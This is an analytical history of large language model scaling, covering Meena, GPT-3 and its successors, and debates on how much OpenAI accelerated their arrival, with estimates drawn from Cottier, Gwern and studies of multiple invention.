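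Meena came closest to a test of scale for its own sake. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked whether a chatbot needed hand-designed components or only a bigger network and more data. They trained Meena on 40 billion words of public conversations from social media. People then judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, because a bot that always answers "I don't know" makes sense but is useless. The average of the two percentages gave these scores:

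- people: 86%
- Meena, with extra filtering of its replies: 79%
- Meena, without it: 72%
- Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two older chatbots: 56% each
- DialoGPT, a smaller neural network from Microsoft: 48%

Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in these scores across versions of Meena. Google now had good evidence that a lower loss made a language model more useful for conversation. Neither Baidu in 2017 nor Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020 had shown that a lower loss would make a model more useful. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a model might reach a human-level score if perplexity fell further, but they did not know whether the trend would continue.

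In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Blender, Facebook's researchers objected that Google employees had conducted Meena's conversations and knew which bot they were talking to. They also objected that Google had not released the model, so nobody outside the company could check the scores. Both objections were reasonable, although Facebook had a rival chatbot to promote.

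Meena used so much compute because it trained for so long, not because it was especially large. The network trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. It began to overfit, so the team had to add dropout. Meena's context held only a few turns of conversation, which suited a chatbot but left little room to try other tasks.

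OpenAI designed GPT-3 as an experiment on scale. It trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Training the seven smaller models added only 14% to the compute used for the largest, based on the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. This let OpenAI compare abilities across a 1,400-fold range of sizes.

### How people received GPT-3

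GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, with no further training. A user could write three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and let the model continue the pattern. GPT-2 had shown some ability to do tasks it had not been trained for, but GPT-3 was much better at learning from examples.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers about GPT-3. They found it remarkable that its abilities came just from a larger model and more data. Several expected even larger models to be better at learning new skills from a few examples. One compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different kinds of expertise.

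The GPT-3 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020. By April 2021 it had about 700 citations, compared with about 150 for the older Meena paper, according to Patterson and colleagues. Newspapers also covered the model. Ben Cottier found that public excitement rose sharply only after people with access from OpenAI began to post demonstrations on Twitter. OpenAI had tried to write the paper without hype.

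Public access helps explain why GPT-3 had more influence than Meena. Anyone could judge GPT-3's output from the demonstrations, whereas Google had released conversations with Meena but not the model.

### Who followed

Cottier examined the spread of such models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by a research organisation. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself, and surveyed others more briefly. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to be dense, predict text and use at least 10²³ FLOP in training. He found 13 such models by September 2022, among them these:

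| Date | Organisation | Country | Model | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind | United Kingdom | Gopher | 280 |
| May 2021 | Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA | 204 |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 178 |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 |
| October 2021 | Inspur | China | Yuan 1.0 | 245 |
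| December 2021 | Baidu | China | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 |
| April 2022 | Google | United States | PaLM | 540 |
| May 2022 | Meta | United States | OPT-175B | 175 |
| August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | China | GLM-130B | 130 |

The date for Gopher is when DeepMind finished training it, and the other dates are when models were announced. Gopher used 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was the first model to outperform it, seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not see that DeepMind had caught up.

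The seven months also understate DeepMind's lag, because they run from GPT-3's publication, not the end of its training, to the completion of DeepMind's model. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about 14 months before DeepMind finished its model. That date is doubtful, since Patterson and colleagues list the training run under 2020. If it is right, OpenAI finished GPT-3 before Google trained Meena, even though Google published first.

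Parameter count can be a poor measure of capability among dense models too. Huawei and several Chinese partners trained PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, on about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's compute differ by a factor of ten, so he gave it a 50% chance of matching GPT-3.

Most of these companies wanted a strong model of their own, but Meta, formerly Facebook, set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded after 23 months. Its model, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tests used for both. Meta published the training code and gave researchers the model's parameters on request. Cottier estimates that Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3, and that its final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of GPT-3's. Most of the saving came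 from Meta's use of newer A100 chips.

### What held the others back

Cottier concluded that large and small organisations faced different obstacles. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had the computing power, data and engineers, but did not realise how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with scale. The main obstacle for smaller groups was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of people who knew how to train very large models.

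For the smaller groups, his cost estimates support his view. He estimates that an average project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range from 3 to 81 times. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000, a small part of the total. Experienced people could reduce the computing cost somewhat by making fewer failed attempts and keeping the chips busier. He estimates that only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with $2 million of compute. Four people with two years of combined experience with billion-parameter models might have managed it with $10 million.

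No university, small company or independent group seems to have built a GPT-3-like model alone in the first two years after GPT-3. The successful developers were companies with at least $10 million, or partners of such companies. Some smaller groups, such as EleutherAI and the BLOOM project, took part because sponsors gave them free compute. Cottier ranks such sponsorship as the second most important factor that sped up later developers, after publicity about GPT-3 and ahead of free software for training large models.

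Cottier's conclusion about Google rests on less evidence. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with BERT, told him that Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether such a model would have been a priority. Cottier consulted about 30 experts. He warns that he generalised from a few cases and that many of his conclusions are based partly on intuition.

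Google's record supports a slightly different version of his claim. In 2016 its researchers wrote that size mattered, in 2017 they aimed for a trillion parameters, and in 2020 they found that lower perplexity made a better chatbot. But Google had not concentrated its resources on one large, dense, general-purpose model. Before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google had spread the equivalent of more than half of GPT-3's training compute across T5, a model for many language tasks, Meena, a chatbot, and GShard, a translator.

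Google announced PaLM almost two years after GPT-3, but by September 2021 it had already trained LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities* puts LaMDA's training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's, but Cottier judged that LaMDA's pretrained version was probably weaker overall than GPT-3. Google was therefore willing to use as much compute as OpenAI well before PaLM, though again for a dialogue system.

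### Shared designs, software and people

These laboratories read one another's papers, used the same software and hired from one another, so the dates of their models cannot show how quickly each would have built a large model alone. Google's language model paper of February 2016 thanks Ilya Sutskever for his help, although he had by then co-founded OpenAI.

Megatron, the largest dense language model of its time, is the clearest case of GPT-2's influence. Shoeybi and colleagues copied GPT-2's design and included OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's dataset, in their training text. Without GPT-2, Nvidia might have demonstrated its software on another kind of model. Three of the six researchers behind Megatron, Patrick LeGresley, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, had also worked with Dario Amodei on Baidu's speech recogniser.

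Nvidia then released its code, which it had built around OpenAI's published design. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 as a graduate student, said that with this code and enough money a high school student could do the same. Later developers used the code to build Jurassic-1-Jumbo, OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, and it helped them catch up with OpenAI.

Groups that built models after GPT-3 also saved time by copying settings. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the planning study for BLOOM, followed GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's training settings in its experiments. EleutherAI also took its settings from GPT-3, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month. Microsoft competed with OpenAI by training Turing-NLG, but it also supplied the computers for GPT-3.

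DeepMind began to scale up its language models before OpenAI announced GPT-3, which suggests that it did not need GPT-3 to become interested in large language models. Its early start is much weaker evidence of what it would have done had OpenAI never existed, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the Gopher paper, had come to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that the work began soon after he arrived, as part of research on making AI systems safe through communication with people, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push".

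## Would large language models have come without OpenAI, and how much later?

The claim that large language models would have come without OpenAI can mean that such models would exist by now, that one as large as GPT-3 would have existed by a particular year, or that the same kind of company would have led the work. OpenAI was an unusual leader, a young laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI and whose computers came from Microsoft. If Google had instead built the first model of GPT-3's size in 2022 and kept it for its own products, large language models would still exist, but the first one of that size would have come two years later and from a different kind of company.

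Hardly anyone disputes that large language models would have come without OpenAI. Even writers who give it most of the credit for GPT-3 accept that somebody would eventually have built something similar. They disagree about how much later that would have happened and who would have led.

### Compute, text, curves and customers

The argument that large language models would probably have been developed no matter who led the field has four premises: computing was cheap, text was free, researchers had published learning curves, and better models earned companies money.

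Several companies could afford the computing, and OpenAI had done little to make it affordable. Gamers had paid for the development of graphics processors, and Google had designed its own chips. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017.

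The price of compute was also falling. Ben Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run for its copy of GPT-3 cost a seventh of what OpenAI's had cost two years earlier, which is equivalent to the price halving every eight or nine months. Google's chatbot Meena had used a little over a third of GPT-3's compute, so at that rate a company spending no more than Google spent on Meena could have paid for GPT-3's compute about a year after Meena, in early 2021. This estimate is rough because both of Cottier's figures are uncertain and most of the saving came from a single new generation of chips.

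Text was even less of an obstacle, since Google had plenty by 2007 and anyone could download Common Crawl. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that computing for an average project of this kind cost 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw text.

Baidu and a group of academics had both published scaling curves before OpenAI did, but few people found them convincing. Gwern took scaling more seriously than most, and even he thought the results from Megatron, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG suggested that the curves had begun to bend. He expected that models much larger than 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Managers at Google had at least as much reason to doubt that scaling would keep working.

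The commercial reward is the most doubtful of the four premises. Google could use a better translation system at once, but it had less obvious uses for a model that continued any text a user gave it. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that the company was very sceptical about putting generative models even into internal products. She said ethical concerns were the main reason it had not released LaMDA. She knew this could sound like public relations but believed her managers were sincere.

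By the end of 2017 Google had the chips, the text and the transformer, and its researchers could read Baidu's scaling paper. By May 2020 it still had not built a model like GPT-3. These preconditions make it very likely that somebody would have built one without OpenAI, but they don't help much in estimating when, since Google had had most of them in place for more than two years.

### Gwern and his critic

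Gwern's explanation was that Google had the money, the chips and the people but did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks will become generally intelligent if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data.

In his account, the research group Google Brain was too practical to spend millions of dollars on such a speculative idea. It built sparse models like GShard because it expected to use them in Google Translate. DeepMind hoped to reach AGI by identifying the parts of a mammal's brain and recreating them one at a time. Its researchers would scale up a design that had already solved a hard problem, as they had with Go, but they would not risk the company on one idea.

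OpenAI could not match DeepMind's funding or staff, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that researchers already had the ideas and needed data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work. Gwern thought rivals could have copied OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He was judging them from outside, by their papers and public remarks.

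In an online discussion that summer, a critic replied that conviction matters only in the short run, because companies can notice that bigger models work better without having a theory of intelligence. The critic said that Nvidia had trained its model with 8.3 billion parameters as "practically an afterthought", and that Microsoft seemed to have trained Turing-NLG mainly to test its software. Companies would spend more on such models as they found uses for them. The critic granted that OpenAI could attempt leaps that others could not, but argued that the others would get there "one paper at a time" and that the difference was "at best a handful of years".

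The critic also thought that a company could approve an investment of under $5 million without any philosophy. Cottier later estimated that computing for the whole GPT-3 project cost $49 million, about ten times as much, so the decision was harder than the critic supposed.

Gwern agreed that scaling would happen eventually, but he argued that companies had ignored profitable ideas before. He summed this up in a rule that someone attempts an ambitious project only when the available resources, multiplied by that person's fanaticism, exceed some threshold. Under this rule, researchers can be less fanatical when hardware is cheaper. (He wrote the rule as an inequality with the sign reversed, as another reader pointed out.)

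Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards with a launch price of $500 each, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500. Plenty of companies could have spent far more on neural networks years earlier, but they had not. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted this pattern in 1998. He wrote that supercomputers would be powerful enough for AI long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. One example is BlueGene/L, a supercomputer used for nuclear weapons work, which could have trained GPT-2 by Dynomight's calculation.

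AlexNet is a weaker example than it seems, because a large dataset was missing as well as hardware. Gwern wrote that companies could have used the method years or even decades earlier, but ImageNet contained no images until the second half of 2008. A critic objected instead that it is hard to be fanatical about something that has produced no results. Neural networks had produced many results by 2020, so a company considering a larger language model needed much less faith than a vision researcher had needed in 2005.

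Another participant compared Google to the carmakers, who were slow to switch to electric cars even though they could have seen at any time in the previous fifteen years that these were the future. The critic had more confidence in executives and thought they would surely ask why a competitor had something so powerful when they did not.

Gwern noted that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, no rival had published a dense model larger than Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind was about to start training Gopher, which it kept secret for a year. The run took 920 hours in November and December 2020, so it must have begun within about four weeks of Gwern's count. Published models were therefore a poor guide to what Google's laboratories believed.

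Gwern later revised his view of Google Brain and DeepMind, writing in 2022 that both had "moved enormously towards scaling" since GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He had written in his essay that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, but a note from October 2025 on the essay's question of whether one would follow now reads "Roughly, yes."

The speed of the change supports the critic, because a laboratory that can change course within months was not held back by much. But most of the change came after OpenAI had shown that the idea worked, so it doesn't show how long Google would have taken alone. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that scientists were already about halfway to an answer once they knew one existed, and that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. The GPT-3 paper similarly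 showed other laboratories that large language models could work.

### Ben Cottier's estimates

Cottier tried to put numbers on OpenAI's effect. He made three estimates, each with a 90% range:

- GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (5 to 17 months).
- Knowledge of GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months (1 to 18 months).
- If OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another group would have taken six months (1 to 18 months) to discover either a model as capable or the scaling laws.

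The figure of 11 months is a weighted average.

| Basis | Expected date of GPT-3 | Months after the real date | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Trend for systems with ten times the average compute | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | 11 | 100% | 10.9 |

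Cottier got the 2022 date by extending Epoch AI's trend lines until they reached GPT-3's compute. He thought this was probably too late, because the lines mainly describe an average system and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive. He then found that individual language models commonly used ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. The trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute in late July 2020. The remark came from someone who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory and thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier acknowledges that this guess about GPT-3's influence is different from an estimate of when people expected such a model.

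He chose the weights by judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on them. Dropping the average trend lowers the estimate to about 5 months, and dropping the 2-month figure raises it to about 20.

The range of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. Cottier gave each of the three figures a range of about ten months either way. If their errors are independent, the range for the weighted average is:

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months either way

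This matches Cottier's result. But two of the figures come from the same data and the same trend, so they probably err in the same direction, and Cottier says the range should be wider. If all three erred together, the range would run from 1 to 21 months. Even that range depends on treating 2 months and 25 months as imprecise measurements of one quantity, when they come from different ideas of what an expert would have expected.

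Cottier's comparison with the trend also makes GPT-3 look less exceptional. Google's Meena used about 11 times the trend level of compute for its date, so it stood out about as much as GPT-3 did four months later. Google's 2016 translation system used more than 300 times the trend level, so the company had evidently been willing to spend heavily on language for years.

Cottier based his estimate of a six-month speed-up at Google and DeepMind partly on what Geoffrey Irving told him about the "organizational push" at DeepMind. Cottier could not tell whether the speed-up came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the GPT-3 paper, or from the excitement that followed.

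The remaining estimate is of how long another group would have needed to discover a similar model or the scaling laws, whichever came first. Academics had already published a similar law in 2019, so a short estimate would not imply that a similar model would have come soon.

Cottier's other figures suggest a longer wait for the model. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. If knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, it would otherwise have finished 13 months after that publication, in June 2021. With Cottier's range of 1 to 18 months for the speed-up, the wait would have been between 8 and 25 months. Cottier does not make this calculation, and another laboratory might have trained such a model sooner.

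People at OpenAI worried that a rival might publish a model like GPT-3 first. Cottier estimates that they published the GPT-3 paper four months later than they could have, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the wait was tense because OpenAI stood to lose if somebody else published first. They evidently did not think they had years to spare, though their fear is not evidence that any rival was close.

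### Removing a company instead of a paper

Cottier's estimates are for a world without GPT-3 or the papers about it, but with OpenAI. In that world, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would still have existed, Nvidia would still have copied GPT-2's design for Megatron, and Irving would still have gone from OpenAI to DeepMind. The compute trend also includes OpenAI's own systems. Without any of these, the delay would probably have been longer.

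But without OpenAI, its founders and early staff could have worked elsewhere. Sutskever was at Google before he co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei left Google to join it in 2016. If they had stayed, two of the strongest believers in scale would have been at the company with the most suitable chips. They would have had to persuade Google's managers but would not have needed to raise a billion dollars from Microsoft.

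In an online debate in 2023, one participant guessed that something like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had neither scaled up GPT-2 nor invested in training its models on human feedback. The participant reached this figure only by "eyeballing" and asked for better estimates. Another participant thought that Google and others had been only about six months from releasing similar products. These guesses do not directly conflict, because by late 2022 Google had been able to learn from GPT-3 for more than two years.

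The person who guessed three to seven years also explained why people disagree so much. If progress depends only on the price of computing, OpenAI's heavy spending produced early a model that others would soon have been able to afford, and didn't change when later models would arrive. But the participant thought progress was closer to a series of discoveries, each of which makes the next possible, so making one early brings forward everything that follows.

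With GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that spending far more on computing produced a much more useful language model. Anyone willing to spend the money could have discovered the same thing, and the experiment got cheaper every year. A delay of several decades without OpenAI is therefore hard to believe, but a delay of several years is possible.

### A world without worried founders

Some people trace the growth of AI to those who warned about its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, also helped introduce founders to funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar warnings to a wider public. On this view, their warnings drew ambitious people into the field, and some of those people founded or funded companies that tried to build AGI more safely than others would.

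In 2025 David Manheim, who researches AI policy, imagined a history without this influence, in which nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet still appears, and the transformer still comes out of work on translation. In 2021 cloud companies quietly begin to sell language models somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability. Customers use them for office work, and few people see a reason to make them much larger. Hobbyists are the first to notice how much models improve with size, but they cannot afford to build still larger ones, and the big companies quietly take up the idea.

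In this story, models reach the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, both about three years later than in reality. Progress then speeds up because chips have become much cheaper by then. By 2028 the imagined world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress.

A reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours, with progress only six months to a year behind by 2025. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, films had long shown robots taking over, and the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn wide public attention. Moravec and others were already predicting when computers would match people. Yudkowsky's introductions may have sped things up a little, but many people were looking for similar opportunities and some would have met anyway.

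Manheim answered that people who reason this way treat technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with their goals and incentives, would have made language models their focus if they had led the field. He also argued that technologies can stall when investors lose interest, citing solar power in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought that founders' aims shape what a company builds, and pointed to the differences between AI companies that began with a concern for safety and those that did not.

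Microsoft and Facebook had both trained large language models before GPT-3, so they did not need its example to start, though such models might not have become the centre of their plans without it. Solar power is a doubtful comparison for language models because it had to compete with cheap electricity from other sources, whereas neural networks had already made Google's translations better than its older methods could.

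Manheim says his story is not evidence. It also changes too many things at once to show the effect of removing OpenAI alone. DeepMind and Anthropic disappear too, and ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms. This licensing helps explain why the imagined world catches up so fast.

In OpenAI's early years, people there often argued that slower progress in AI would let unused computing power build up, making the jump more sudden when somebody finally trained much larger models. If they were right, a three-year delay to GPT-3 could have delayed its successors by much less, as developers caught up.

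### How often do two groups have the same idea?

The history of other inventions offers another way to judge the delay, because many had a second inventor close behind. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

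In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that a list of examples shows only that such coincidences are possible. Finding out how common they are requires counting the ideas that only one group had, which researchers have tried to do in several ways.

| Sample | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academics surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
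| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents, applications from about 1996 to 2012 | At most 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the figure for 1966. In the survey, 1.2% of the academics said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about twice that. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is also a plausible rate for the new terms, since the 5.6% includes cases where the same person used a term in two papers.

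Clancy uses these rates to ask what happens if the discoverer gives up. If somebody else has a 2.5% chance each year of publishing the same idea, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, and the average wait is 40 years. Cottier's six months looks very short by comparison.

GPT-3 was not an average paper, though, and Clancy's subtitle describes independent discovery as "relatively common for ideas we know will be big". After GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, many people knew that very large language models were a big idea. Before then only a few believed it, and most of the people Gwern names as believers in scale worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Clancy's exception therefore applies much better to the race after GPT-3 than to the years before it.

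The scaling laws fit Lemley's pattern better. In 2017, Google and Baidu each measured how error falls as data grows, and they published their results five months apart. The academic formula appeared in September 2019, and OpenAI's laws followed four months later, in January 2020. By contrast, Cottier doubts that independent discovery had much to do with the models that followed GPT-3, because their developers already knew about GPT-3.

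Science during wars and political rivalries gives another reason for caution. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists largely lost touch with colleagues on the other side. The share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the subjects of their papers drifted apart. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians could miss each other's discoveries for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

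Capable people can therefore overlook an important idea for a long time, especially if nobody around them is working on it. Google's researchers were much less isolated. They had invented the transformer, read the same papers as OpenAI's staff, and sometimes moved between the two companies. But without OpenAI, they would have had fewer of the papers and colleagues that kept them in touch with the idea.

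### Who would have led

Without OpenAI, Google, including DeepMind, would most likely have led the development of large language models. It had its own chips and had come closest to matching the compute used to train GPT-3. In 2020 Gwern was unsure about Chinese companies. Baidu had published important research, but he thought that plentiful money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing effort away from other work.

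If Google had led the development of large language models, the public might not have encountered them until well after Google built them. OpenAI needed revenue to pay for its next model, which gave it a strong reason to let customers use GPT-3, whereas Google had plenty of revenue from other businesses and was cautious about releasing text generators. In 2022 Gwern remarked that Google's laboratories seemed unable to turn their work into products the public could see, and that their researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

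Without OpenAI, Anthropic would probably not exist in its present form, since Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders had worked there. DeepMind would still have been trying to build AGI, as it had since 2010, but within Google, with no need to focus entirely on language models and no GPT-3 to compete with.
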